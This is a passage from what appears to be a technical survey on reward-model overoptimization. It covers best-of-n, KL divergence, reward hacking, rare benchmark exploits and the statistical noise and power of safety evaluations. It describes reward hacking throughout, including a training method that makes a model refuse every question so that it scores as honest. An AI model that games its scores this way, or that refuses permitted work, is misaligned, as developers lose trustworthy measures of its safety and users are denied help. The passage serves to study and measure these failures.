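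The Pythia scores on random tokens and the Starling scores on model-written text were both close to normally distributed. The Starling scores on random tokens were ambiguous, because one outlier suggested a heavy tail but the Hill estimate did not support it. Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the model-written text, since no one starts RLHF from a model that writes random tokens.

Sampling rarely produces text with extreme scores, so the researchers also searched for high-scoring text directly, changing tokens step by step to raise the reward. The best text scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, and the starting model was extremely unlikely to write it. A model that produced this text 1% of the time would raise its average reward by only about 0.02, with a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the starting model. Picking the best of 1.7 million answers has the same KL divergence and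 would raise the reward far more. The strategy in Theorem 1, which raises the average reward with little KL divergence, therefore did not work against this reward model.

These results are some evidence that ordinary reward models have light tails, but they leave several possibilities open:

- The tests measured the whole score and not the error. A light-tailed score could hide a heavy-tailed error if quality happened to cancel it, though Kwa and colleagues consider this unusual.
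- The search covered very little of the more than 10^2000 possible token sequences. Zhang and colleagues describe token-level attacks on reward models that do give heavy-tailed rewards.
- A flaw that affects one text in 100,000 would be absent from a sample of 30,000 about three times in four.
- The errors may not be independent of quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found real quality falling under strong optimization, which light, independent errors cannot explain. Kwa and colleagues think dependence is the likely reason.

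The tests also provide little evidence about the scores agents use to compare training methods, where each candidate is a whole method and its score is a pass rate on a benchmark.

### Rare exploits on a bounded score

A pass rate can't exceed 100%, so a benchmark's errors can't have a heavy tail in the strict sense. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge the same point for reward models, noting that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart. One could therefore argue that the heavy-tail theorems don't matter for safety benchmarks.

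But a search can fail in much the same way without any unlimited errors. All it needs is a small fraction ε of candidates that score near the top without being safe. For example, a training method might teach the model to refuse every question, on a benchmark that counts refusals as honest. If the candidates are independent draws, the chance that a pool of n contains at least one exploit is

1 − (1 − ε)^n

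| Share of candidates that exploit the score | 150 candidates | 1,600 candidates | Candidates needed for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 14% | 80% | 693 |
| 1% | 78% | more than 99.99% | 69 |

A search of 1,600 would therefore probably find an exploit that a search of 150 would probably miss. Gui and colleagues use the same expression to bound the effect of a flaw in the scoring. If two proxies rank candidates equally well except in the top fraction δ of scores, the average quality of their winners can differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^n times the range of quality. So a flaw confined to the top 0.1% has little effect until n is in the hundreds, and ordinary accuracy tests on a few dozen methods would not reveal it.

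We can see the effect on divergence by adding exploits to the last section's example, which had an average method at 80%, a 200-item benchmark and normal errors. Each exploit has a measured score of 99% and a real score of 60%. We assume that exploits make up 0.1% of all candidates and that one always wins if the pool contains any.

| | 150 candidates | 1,600 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Real score of the winner without exploits | 88.7% | 91.0% |
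| Divergence without exploits | 4.3 points | 5.5 points |
| Average real score with exploits | 84.7% | 66.3% |
| Average divergence with exploits | 9.1 points | 32.2 points |

The larger search now produces a winner that is worse on average than the typical method in the pool. This overoptimization occurs with no error above 39 points in the example. The averages also combine two different outcomes. With 150 candidates, 86% of searches find no exploit and end with a gap of about 4 points, while the other 14% end with a gap of 39 points. A team that runs one search and re-tests its winner will usually see the small gap, and might wrongly expect a small gap from a larger search too.

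Exploits this rare barely widen the spread of the scores, so they are hard to detect from it. If they were the only source of error, the standard deviation of the errors would be about 1.2 points, and they add much less than that to the 2.8 points from sampling noise. Even with the correct standard deviation, the bell-curve formula would predict a gap of about 6 points at 1,600 candidates, but the true average is 32.

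An even simpler case appears in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), where a model can give three answers. Two appear 49% of the time each and have acceptabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. The third has an acceptability of 0.4 and appears only 2% of the time, but a flaw in the reward gives it the highest score. The paper uses this example to show how training can make the model concentrate on the bad answer. Best-of-n selection, which picks the highest-scoring of n answers, also favors the bad answer as n grows. Average acceptability is 0.74 for a random answer and 0.84 for the best of 4, but it drops below 0.74 at the best of 19 and reaches 0.42 at the best of 150.

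The value of ε is the weak point of this model. No published measurement of it for training methods appears to exist, and it surely depends on the benchmark. Gui and colleagues studied learned reward models across 65 combinations of task and model, and found 6, all in code generation, in which the top-scoring eighth of answers was worse than average. This suggests that such flaws cluster in particular tasks, so a developer can't use a value of ε from one benchmark for another.

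The formula probably understates the risk when agents learn from each other. Other agents will probably build on an exploit that scores well, so exploits become more common as the search goes on. An agent that reasons about how the judge works may also find exploits more often than random variation would. Both effects make ε rise with n. Human code review counteracts this by removing some exploits before they can win.

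### When a perfect optimizer does worse than a weak one

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider the extreme case of an agent that can find the best possible plan for its proxy. The proxy is a fixed reward, chosen by a designer, that depends only on outcomes. The agent knows how its environment works and carries out the plan with the highest expected reward.

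Marklund and colleagues compare the agent with two baselines. One is an agent that knows nothing about its environment or its goal, such as a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network. It would fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The other is a highly capable agent with a goal unrelated to what people want, which might rearrange the world into something worthless. They consider situations where the first agent's result is much better than the second's, and they define a catastrophe as a result below a safety threshold between the two.

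Their main theorem gives a minimum amount of information that the proxy must contain about the designer's real preferences if the agent is to stay above the threshold:

information ≥ (1/a) × D

Here a is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome it aimed for. D is the KL divergence between two coin flips, one that lands heads with probability s, the safety threshold, and one that lands heads with probability b. The value of b is the mean of the true reward plus half its standard deviation, which is roughly how well an agent does with an unrelated goal. Intuitively, the designer has to identify about 1/a safe outcomes because the agent may be unable to reach any given one.

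The theorem has two strong conditions. The true value of each outcome must be an independent draw from the same distribution, so learning about one outcome reveals nothing about the others. The true values must also be independent of which outcomes the agent can reach. Marklund and colleagues relax the first condition in a second theorem, where outcomes fall into known groups and those in the same group have the same true value. The limit then depends on how easily the agent can reach a group, so it is usually weaker.

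The minimum number of bits the proxy needs depends on values that nobody has measured. If s is 0.5, b is 0.01 and a is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, which is tiny compared with AI training data. For a coding agent at a large company, Marklund and colleagues suggest terabytes for each outcome and millions or billions of outcomes. That would make a safe proxy unattainable, but their estimate requires b to be astronomically small. The theorem is a strong reason for concern only if most reachable outcomes are close to worthless.

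A third theorem, *Goldilocks' Law*, concerns weaker optimization, in which a KL penalty discourages the agent from moving away from the best uninformed plans. However little information a designer can pass on, there is some proxy and some level of optimization pressure at which the agent does better than the uninformed baseline, provided only that those uninformed plans sometimes differ in how good they really are. The theorem does not guarantee an improvement for a given proxy or provide a way to find the right level of pressure.

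A search over 150 training methods is much weaker than the agent in these theorems, so the catastrophe result does not apply to it directly. The number of candidates acts as the optimization pressure, and under Goldilocks' Law a moderate search on a flawed benchmark could still be worthwhile. To reduce the risk, Marklund and colleagues suggest limiting the pressure, by keeping the agent close to a known starting point or stopping early. They also suggest revising the proxy as the designer sees what the agent does, because their theorems assume a proxy fixed in advance. In a search for training methods, revising the proxy would mean changing the benchmark whenever someone finds a method that games it, and rescoring the earlier candidates.

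## How noisy safety evaluations of language models are

The earlier worked examples assumed 2.8 points of sampling noise, which comes from the choice of the 200 test items and from randomness in the model's answers. Real safety scores also vary with the random seed used in training, the model that grades the answers and the wording of the prompts. These effects limit how small an improvement a search can detect, and researchers have measured most of them.

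### The standard error of a pass rate

If a model passes a fraction p of N independent items, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p)/N)

| Items | Standard error at 50% | At 70% | At 90% | 95% interval around 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10.0 points | 9.2 | 6.0 | ± 18.0 |
| 200 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 2.1 | ± 6.4 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.9 | ± 2.8 |

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the error in an evaluation score into two parts. One comes from the choice of questions, since some are harder than others, and the other from randomness in the model's answers. If the model's chance of passing is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, randomness in the answers makes up two thirds of the variance, which is the most that repeating the questions can remove. Asking each question twice cuts the total variance by a third, and asking it six times cuts it by 56%.

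Miller advises against reducing the randomness by lowering the *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, because this changes the behaviour under test. It can also increase the other part of the error, the variance between questions. A model that passes a true-or-false question 60% of the time at normal temperature might always pass it at temperature zero, so questions with slightly different pass rates can move to 0% or 100%. In Miller's example, this triples the variance between questions.

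### Randomness in answers and in training

*The Instability of Safety*, a 2025 paper, measured how often a model's decision whether to refuse a request changes between runs. The average flip rate was 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. Testing each prompt once misclassified 7.6% of prompts. These flips partly cancel in a benchmark average. If a fifth of 200 prompts each had a 50% chance of passing and the rest never changed, the pass rate would have a standard deviation of 1.6 points between runs.

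Tests of AI agents may vary more, because an agent takes many steps and a small early change can alter everything after it. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026), which tests whether attackers can lead agents into unsafe actions, ran the same 60 cases three times. The attacks succeeded 25, 25 and 29 times, a standard deviation of 3.8 percentage points in the success rate. Three runs are too few to estimate this precisely, but it is smaller than the 6.4 points the formula gives for 60 cases, as expected when the cases stay the same.

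Training adds another source of variation. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained small models on ordinary instruction data, repeating each run with five random seeds, and measured how many of the 440 unsafe requests in the SORRY-Bench benchmark each model fulfilled. In the most extreme case, the same model trained on the same data for the same time fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests, depending on the seed. This 9-point range across five runs suggests a standard deviation of about 4 points, though results in the typical setting must vary less.

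Whether a lucky seed counts as noise depends on what the developer plans to use. If they deploy the trained model itself, part of its advantage may be real. If they plan to apply the method again to a larger model, as Chen and colleagues did, the luck won't carry over.

### Judges and wording

Many safety benchmarks use a language model as the judge, and the same judge can grade the same answer differently on a second run. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) uses 5% as the typical rate of these changes for Claude and Gemini judges. They happen even at temperature zero because, as *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) explains, servers process requests in batches, which slightly alters the calculations and can change a close decision. Averaging several runs makes scores more stable. In *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026), most of the improvement came within the first five runs, and with ten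 runs the score for each scenario was stable to about one point out of 100.

Different judges also disagree with each other, and re-running one of them does not reduce that disagreement. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three judges grade 141 answers by four models to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. He varied the wording of the judges' instructions and repeated the grading, then estimated how much each factor contributed to the variance of the average score:

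| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Choice of judge | 43.8% |
| Differences between items | 20.8% |
| Judges disagreeing about particular items | 16.7% |
| Wording that affects some judges more than others | 12.4% |
| Wording alone | under 0.5% |
| Re-running the same judge | under 0.5% |

In this test and a similar one on political content, the usual error bars were less than half as wide as they should have been. Adding test items makes the problem worse, because the error bars narrow while the uncertainty about the judge stays the same. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each halved the standard error at nine times the cost. A design costing 120 times as much reduced it by only another 5%.

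The wording of the questions given to the tested model can matter much more. Messing cites earlier work in which formatting choices alone produced a 76-point spread in accuracy.

If a search uses one judge throughout, the judge's general leniency does little harm because it affects every candidate equally. Leniency towards the evasive style that one training method produces is more harmful. This is a validity error, which the 5% rate of changed grades does not measure.

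### The smallest difference a benchmark can detect

*Statistical power* is the probability that a test will detect a real difference of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. The number of items needed is then

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s²/δ²

where δ is the difference in pass rates and s² is the variance of the difference between the two models' results on an item. For two models that pass about 70% of separate sets of items, s² is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. Testing both on the same items reduces s² if they tend to pass and fail the same ones.

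| Comparison of two models near 70% | Items to detect 3 points | Items to detect 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Separate items for each model | 3,700 | 33,000 |
| Same items, results correlated at 0.5 | 1,800 | 16,500 |
| Same items, results correlated at 0.8 | 730 | 6,600 |

With 200 items, the smallest detectable difference is 12.8 points on separate items and 9.1 points on shared items with a correlation of 0.5. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) calculated that its 200 items per group could reliably detect only differences of at least about 13 or 14 points when pass rates are between 50% and 70%. Its comparisons for individual models had between 42% and 80% power, so some would have missed a real effect more than half the time.

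Larger question sets also detect smaller differences between models in practice. *Music I Care About* (2026), a benchmark of music perception, tested this by drawing ten random sets of questions at each of several sizes. The smallest detectable difference was 30 points with 15 questions per set, 8 points with 150, and 2 points with 1,500. These figures pool all ten sets, so a single set of the same size would detect only larger differences.

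Low power also makes it easy to mistake a missed effect for no effect. *JudgeSense* (2026) measured how sensitive judges are to the wording of their instructions. On three of its four tasks, around half the results came from samples too small to detect an effect of the size reported. If a developer finds no significant difference between a method and a cheaper version on 200 items, the cheaper version could still be 5 points less safe.

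### Paired comparisons and clustered items

Pairing helps because hard items are often hard for both models. In the table, two models with a correlation of 0.5 disagree on 21% of the items, and only those items affect the comparison, since the rest cancel out. Models that agents have trained from the same starting point probably agree more often than unrelated models, which makes pairing especially useful in a search.

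*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) compared model decisions on 766 to 2,500 pairs of inputs and found 52 biases of 1.5 to 6.0 points. The smallest were found in experiments with more pairs or a less strict significance threshold. Even so, the confidence intervals of a third of the biases included zero.

Randomness in the answers weakens the benefit of testing two models on the same questions. In Miller's example, the models' chances of passing a question have a correlation of 0.5, but their single answers have a correlation of only 0.17. Detecting a 3-point difference then takes about 3,600 questions. Averaging ten answers to each question reduces this to about 1,000, and removing the randomness completely reduces it to 727. (Miller mistakenly gives 969 for the last case, using a variance of 1/9 where the stated assumptions give 1/12.) With 198 questions, about the size of a typical safety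 benchmark, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 12.9 points to 6.8.

The standard error formula for independent items gives too small a value when items are clustered. If a benchmark contains several questions about one passage, or several paraphrases of one scenario, a model that fails one will often fail the others. Miller found that the correct standard error was 3.05 times larger on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, which makes DROP about as precise as a test of 1,000 independent questions. On MGSM, which has 250 maths problems in ten languages, the correct value was 1.88 times larger.

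Developers often generate safety benchmark items by filling in templates automatically, so results on similar items tend to be correlated. Suppose a benchmark has 200 items made from 25 scenarios with eight paraphrases each, and results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the pass rate is then 1 + 7 × 0.5 = 4.5 times what it would be with 200 independent items, so the benchmark is as precise as one with about 44 independent items. At a 70% pass rate, the standard error rises from 3.2 points to 6.9. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) accounts for this correlation by resampling whole questions instead of individual paraphrases when it calculates its error bars.

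### When failures are rare

When a model passes every item, the standard error formula gives zero, so an upper limit on the failure rate is more informative. A model with failure rate p passes N independent trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^N. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of about 3/N, known as the *rule of three*. The failure rate could still be as high as 11% after 25 clean trials, 1.5% after 200, and 0.3% after 1,000. A rate of 1.5% would mean 15,000 failures per million conversations, if the trials resemble those conversations.

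The limit applies to a model chosen in advance, not to one picked because it scored best in a search. If all 150 candidates had a real failure rate of 1%, about 20 of them would get through 200 trials without a failure.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examines how strongly a test with no failures should favour one failure rate over another. On AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, a perfect score is about 14 times as likely from a model that fails 0.5% of the time as from one that fails 1% of the time, so the benchmark is useful for common failures. But a perfect score is only 1.3 times as likely from a model with a 0.05% failure rate as from one with a 0.1% rate. For failures rarer than about one in 70,000, even 100,000 trials without a failure would not shift the odds between a rate and half that rate by a factor of two.

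Measuring an improvement in a rare failure takes even more data than ruling out a high failure rate. Detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5% takes about 4,670 prompts per model, and with 520 prompts a team would detect it only about 15% of the time.

Kaur recommends better ways of provoking failures instead of longer lists of prompts. Suppose, hypothetically, that a red-teaming procedure succeeded against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed attempt would then be as informative as about 4,400 prompts that produced no failure, if each had a 0.1% chance of exposing an unsafe model. Attack success alone is a poor guide because a procedure that succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe models gives no information about whether a model is safe.

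### How much the August 2026 search could resolve

The study by Chen and colleagues is a useful test case because its appendix gives the benchmark sizes. Each benchmark had at least 25 separately graded items, and the average was about 200. For benchmarks made from templates, the researchers counted scenarios instead of expanded rows, which avoids the most severe clustering.

The leaderboard score is noisier than a pass rate because dividing an improvement by the remaining gap also magnifies its error. With a gap of 0.6, a standard error of 3.2 points becomes 5.4. The agents' score was the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each of three to five benchmarks. With three benchmarks of 200 items and equal progress on each, the standard error of the mean is about 3 points. If a method closes half of the gap on two benchmarks but only a tenth on the third, the standard error rises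 to about 6 points, because a small value has a large effect on a geometric mean. These figures leave out variation from training seeds and the judge, so a lead of a few points on the leaderboard is weak evidence that one method is better than another.

Chen and colleagues also checked whether training had damaged a model's general abilities. They used 300 questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, 200 maths problems from GSM8K and 200 prompts from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions. A method failed only if its 95% confidence interval lay entirely below the untrained model's. With these sample sizes, a method could lose roughly 11 to 13 points and still pass, so the researchers say the check "rules out a collapse rather than certifying that capability is unchanged".

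At a 70% pass rate on 200 items, each model's 95% confidence interval extends 6.4 points either way, so two models' intervals separate only when their scores are 12.7 points apart. Checking for overlap would catch a real drop of that size only about half the time, and would catch a drop 80% of the time only if it were 15 to 17 points. Because all the models answered the same items, a paired test could have flagged measured drops above about 6.4 points without any extra data, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between two models' results on the same items.

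The results suggest that the check missed real damage. IFEval scores fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12.0 points in five cases, and every drop was within the allowed range. If the methods had done no harm, the chance of all ten scores falling would have been below 1%, even accounting for the untrained baseline that several methods shared.

The study's behavioural audits were also noisy. In these audits, one model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and a judge rates the worst of it from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. With 100 audits per method, the 95% intervals were about ± 0.6. The winning method for deception scored 5.65, and a method from the middle of the leaderboard scored 5.42. An experiment of this size can reliably detect only differences of about 1.3 or more, so it can't show whether moving from the middle of the leaderboard to the top made the model safer.

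### Precise scores can still be wrong

None of these methods can detect validity error. Messing notes that it takes outside evidence to tell whether the judge is correct and whether the items cover the right behaviour. Kaur likewise lists statistical power as only one of three requirements. The test inputs must also resemble real use, and good results must come from a general property of the model, not from its having learned to pass the test.

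*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated judges with 6,642 human-verified labels on answers from four open models under several kinds of attack. On a sample balanced between harmful and harmless answers, the judges did only slightly better than chance on average. This probably overstates how often they err in ordinary use, because people labelled only answers that another automated judge had already called harmful, which leaves out most of the easy cases. But the hard cases are the ones that matter when someone selects on the judge's score. One of the attacks generates up to 10,000 answers per request and keeps the one that looks most harmful, and much of its apparent success came from harmless answers that the judge had misclassified.

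## Experiments that optimize against a learned reward model

To watch validity error grow, researchers need a target that they can query thousands of times at little cost. Gao, Schulman and Hilton built one for *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by letting a large reward model stand in for human judges. Their experiment has four steps:

1. A reward model with 6 billion parameters, which OpenAI had trained on human preferences for its InstructGPT model, acts as the *gold* model. Its score is the target.
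2. A language model with 1.2 billion parameters writes pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the gold model marks the better answer in each pair. This gives 100,000 comparisons, of which the researchers hold back a tenth for testing.
3. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learn to predict the gold model's choices. These are the proxies.
4. The researchers optimize the language model's answers against one proxy and score the results with both models.

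They shifted all scores so that the starting model's answers average zero, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of one. A gold score of 1 therefore means one standard deviation better than the starting model's average answer. A reward model gives an answer the same score every time, so the sampling noise e is zero and the whole gap between proxy and gold scores is validity error.

### Converting n to KL divergence

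The researchers optimized with either best-of-n selection among answers to the same prompt or reinforcement learning, which gradually adjusts the language model's weights so that answers with high proxy scores become more common. They compared the two methods by KL divergence from the starting model.

The formula that converts n to KL divergence, which the first section gave without proof, takes a few lines to derive. Rank all possible answers by proxy score and let u be an answer's percentile, from 0 to 1. A random answer is equally likely to have any u. The best of n has density n·u^(n−1), since the other n − 1 answers must all rank lower. The KL divergence is the winner's average value of ln(n·u^(n−1)), or ln n + (n − 1) times its average ln u. That average is −1/n, which gives

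KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The best of 1,000 is 5.9 nats from the starting model and the best of 60,000 is 10.0.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the best-of-n formula for KL divergence is only an upper limit when answers can repeat. If a model has two equally likely answers, the true KL divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value keeps growing with n. The error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely answer. For n = 1,000, this bound is useful only if every answer has a probability well below one in two million. Long answers usually meet that condition, unlike one-word answers.

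### The fitted curves

Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against d = √KL and looked for simple formulas that fit. They settled on

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

where R is the gold score and α and β are positive numbers fitted separately for each method and proxy. The second formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right for very small amounts of training. The researchers tried versions without this flaw, but those extrapolated worse or needed an extra parameter.

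The first curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero, which is at d = α/2β. The gold score there is α²/4β, and it returns to zero at d = α/β. (One of the paper's captions gives α/2β as the maximum score, but that is the position of the peak.) By the same method, the reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gold score is βe^(α/β − 1).

The square root of KL, d, is a natural scale because the bell-curve model is nearly linear in it. For every n from 10 to a million, κ_n is between 1.30 and 1.36 times d. If all the errors were normal and independent of quality, the proxy and gold scores would both rise almost in proportion to d, and β would be close to zero.

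To illustrate the effect of a positive β with made-up coefficients, suppose α is 1, β is 0.25, and the proxy score is 1.3d, roughly what normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of one would give.

| Answers n | KL (nats) | d | Gold score | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.61 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 | 2.21 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 | 3.45 |

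The gold score peaks near n = 150 answers, then falls slowly, and would return to zero only at about 24 million. The gap between the proxy and gold scores triples between n = 10 and n = 1,000, whereas it would only double under the bell-curve model. If the proxy score is proportional to d with slope s, the gap is (s − α)d + βd². The first term grows like √(ln n), as in the bell-curve model. The second grows like ln n, because d² is the KL divergence, so it adds about 2.3β to the gap with each tenfold increase in n, however large n already is.

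The best-of-n formula is better supported than most fitted curves. The researchers chose it when they had data only up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the formula predicted the new gold scores well. The proxy scores were harder to fit. They rise roughly in proportion to d but bend slightly, a straight line fitted them badly, and the formulas tended to underestimate them at high KL. The paper therefore gives a tested formula for the gold score but not for the gap between proxy and gold scores, so the last column of the table is only a rough guide.

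### What moves the peak

As the proxy gets larger, β falls smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of its parameter count. The best-of-n α also changes smoothly with size, while for reinforcement learning a single α fits proxies of every size. These trends let the researchers predict the peak gold score for a proxy of a given size. At the same n, larger proxies generally gave higher gold scores.

More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, both large and small proxies were hardly better than chance. Going over the same 2,000 comparisons four times didn't improve the gold score, but training on four times as many comparisons did.

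The size of the language model being optimized mattered less than the researchers expected. The 6-billion-parameter model started with better answers than the 1.2-billion-parameter model and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about the same. The researchers compared only these two sizes.

They also tested a KL penalty during reinforcement learning. The penalty raised the proxy score at any given KL divergence, but the gold score depended only on the KL divergence reached. Adding the penalty therefore widened the gap between proxy and gold, and it affected the gold score in the same way as stopping early. They caution that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

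Best-of-n stays near the starting model, and its KL divergence from that model grows with the logarithm of n. Without a KL penalty, the KL divergence of reinforcement learning grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, and much of the change affects neither the proxy score nor the true score. The true score therefore takes far more KL divergence to rise, and later to fall, in reinforcement learning than in best-of-n. An amount of KL divergence that is harmless in reinforcement learning could be well past the peak for best-of-n.

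Reinforcement learning and best-of-n look much more alike when the gold score is plotted against the proxy score. Reinforcement learning needs a larger rise in the proxy score to match best-of-n's early gains in the gold score, then peaks at a somewhat higher gold score. The size of the proxy gain is therefore a better guide than the distance moved to how far a result can be trusted.

### Why the gold score falls

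The gold score can't fall in the bell-curve model, or in a similar model with small, bounded errors that are independent of quality. The measured gold scores did fall, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score to extremal Goodhart. The proxy was trained on ordinary answers from the starting model, and strict selection picks out unusual answers that the proxy scores too highly. On this reading, the loss from selecting on noise makes α smaller than the slope of the proxy score, and β measures how badly the proxy fails on unfamiliar answers. The fall in β with size would then mean that larger proxies are more robust. This is an interpretation of the curves, since the researchers did not measure how the errors change with unfamiliarity. Heavy-tailed errors could also make the gold score fall, but Kwa and colleagues found little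 sign of them in tests of ordinary reward models.

If unfamiliarity is the problem, retraining the proxy on fresh answers should help. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting a run of length d into k rounds, each with a new proxy, would raise the final gold score by βd ln k, or 2.3βd for ten rounds. They assumed that α and β stay constant and that the distances covered in each round can be summed. The α term doesn't change, so retraining recovers losses from unfamiliar answers but not those from ordinary noise. They did not test this prediction.

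The paper's sample answers show how much a single prompt can differ from the average curve. To the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers is "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 is a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 is about potholes, and its gold score of 0.55 is higher than that of the correct answer, "A sponge". The gold score is only a stand-in for what people want, and the paper lists the gap between the two as its main limitation, so this kind of experiment leaves out part of the validity error that a real search would face.

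### How the peak depends on the amount of training data

The 2022 experiments varied the amount of training data but produced no formula for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias supply one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, published in September 2026. If the proxy learns from M comparisons and the optimized model may move K nats from its starting point, the best achievable gain in gold reward scales as

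√min(ln M, K)

Two limits produce the minimum. The first is the σ√(2K) limit from the section on well-behaved errors, and the second comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and only some fraction p of them are relevant to a new prompt. If an answer appears in no comparison, the best estimate of its quality is average. The best possible choice is therefore no better than the best of about 2pM normal draws, which limits the gain to σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

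With 300,000 comparisons and a p of 1%, the combined limit stops rising at 8.7 nats, which corresponds to picking the best of roughly 16,000 answers. Drawing more answers can't raise the limit, however good the proxy's training algorithm is. The paper also proves that suitably chosen comparisons reach the limit up to a constant factor, even when the labels are noisy.

In this theory the gold reward levels off and never declines, because the proxy is ideal: it scores each answer by its expected gold reward given the data. An answer unlike anything in the comparisons therefore gets an average score. For such a proxy, the expected divergence is zero however hard anyone optimizes. Nothing makes a neural network trained on the same comparisons give unfamiliar answers an average score, and it may give them very high ones.

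The gold model was Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, which has 70 billion parameters, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The researchers drew 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from a 4-billion-parameter language model and varied M from 600 to 300,000. They tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each and recorded the highest gold reward reached at any n.

| Formula fitted to the peak gold reward | Share of variation explained (0.6B proxy, exact labels) |
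|---|---|
| √(ln M) | 99.2% |
| ln M | 99.0% |
| √M | 80.3% |
| M | 57.1% |

The peak clearly grows very slowly with the amount of data, but it is less certain that it follows √(ln M) exactly. When the labels are exact, the tests favour √(ln M) for the two larger proxies. For the smallest proxies, ln M fits about as well, and slightly better when a third of the labels are wrong. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √(ln M) rises by only 40%, so a 500-fold increase in data raises the peak only modestly.

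These fits describe only the height of the peak. The paper gives no law for the gold reward beyond the peak, so its results neither confirm nor contradict the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. The theory also assumes that gold rewards are normally distributed, but in four prompts that the researchers examined, the rewards had longer tails on the low side.

### Later experiments

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that true quality rises and then falls consistently across training methods and model sizes. This has happened even in methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. A similar pattern appears when a reward model guides the choice of each word as the language model writes. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026), giving the reward model more influence raised the average reward, but the share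 of answers that GPT-4 judged at least as good as a comparison answer fell below 40%. A tight cap on the reward for each token prevented this.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, ran the closest replication of the best-of-n experiment and got less consistent results. They trained proxies with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons and tested them on 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each. The gold score often rose and then fell, especially when the proxy had little training data or a quarter of its labels were wrong. But in some runs it fell from the start, and in others it fell or stayed flat before rising at large n. The formula d(α − βd) with positive coefficients describes only the runs where the score rose and then fell.

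Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that, for any bounded true reward, the average true reward under best-of-n either moves in one direction or has exactly one turning point as n grows. This is wrong. Suppose that answers in the bottom half of proxy scores are bad, those between the 50th and 99th percentiles are good, those between the 99th and 99.99th are bad, and those above are good. The chance that the winner is good is then 49% for one answer, 92% for the best of 5, 6% for the best of 500 and 99% for the best of 50,000. The theorem should hold if true quality itself has at most one turning point along the proxy ranking. A rise or fall in true reward as n grows therefore doesn't prove that the trend will continue in larger searches.

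Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (October 2026) tested judges that read two stories and write a verdict, instead of giving each story a score, in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. The gold judge, with 32 billion parameters, learned from votes on Reddit stories and agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs. Smaller judges then learned from the gold judge's verdicts and trained language models to write stories. Some of the smaller judges reasoned before answering, and others gave only a verdict.

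The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed set of stories, but the models trained with them were usually worse. In seven of eight matched comparisons, models trained with verdict-only judges reached a higher peak gold rating. Models trained with reasoning judges lost an average of 130 Elo points between their peak and the end of training, compared with 60 for models trained with verdict-only judges. (Elo ratings are based on pairwise contests, and a model rated 130 points above another would win about 68% of them.) A reasoning judge with less training and 79.2% accuracy also produced better models than its later version, which had 82.3% accuracy.

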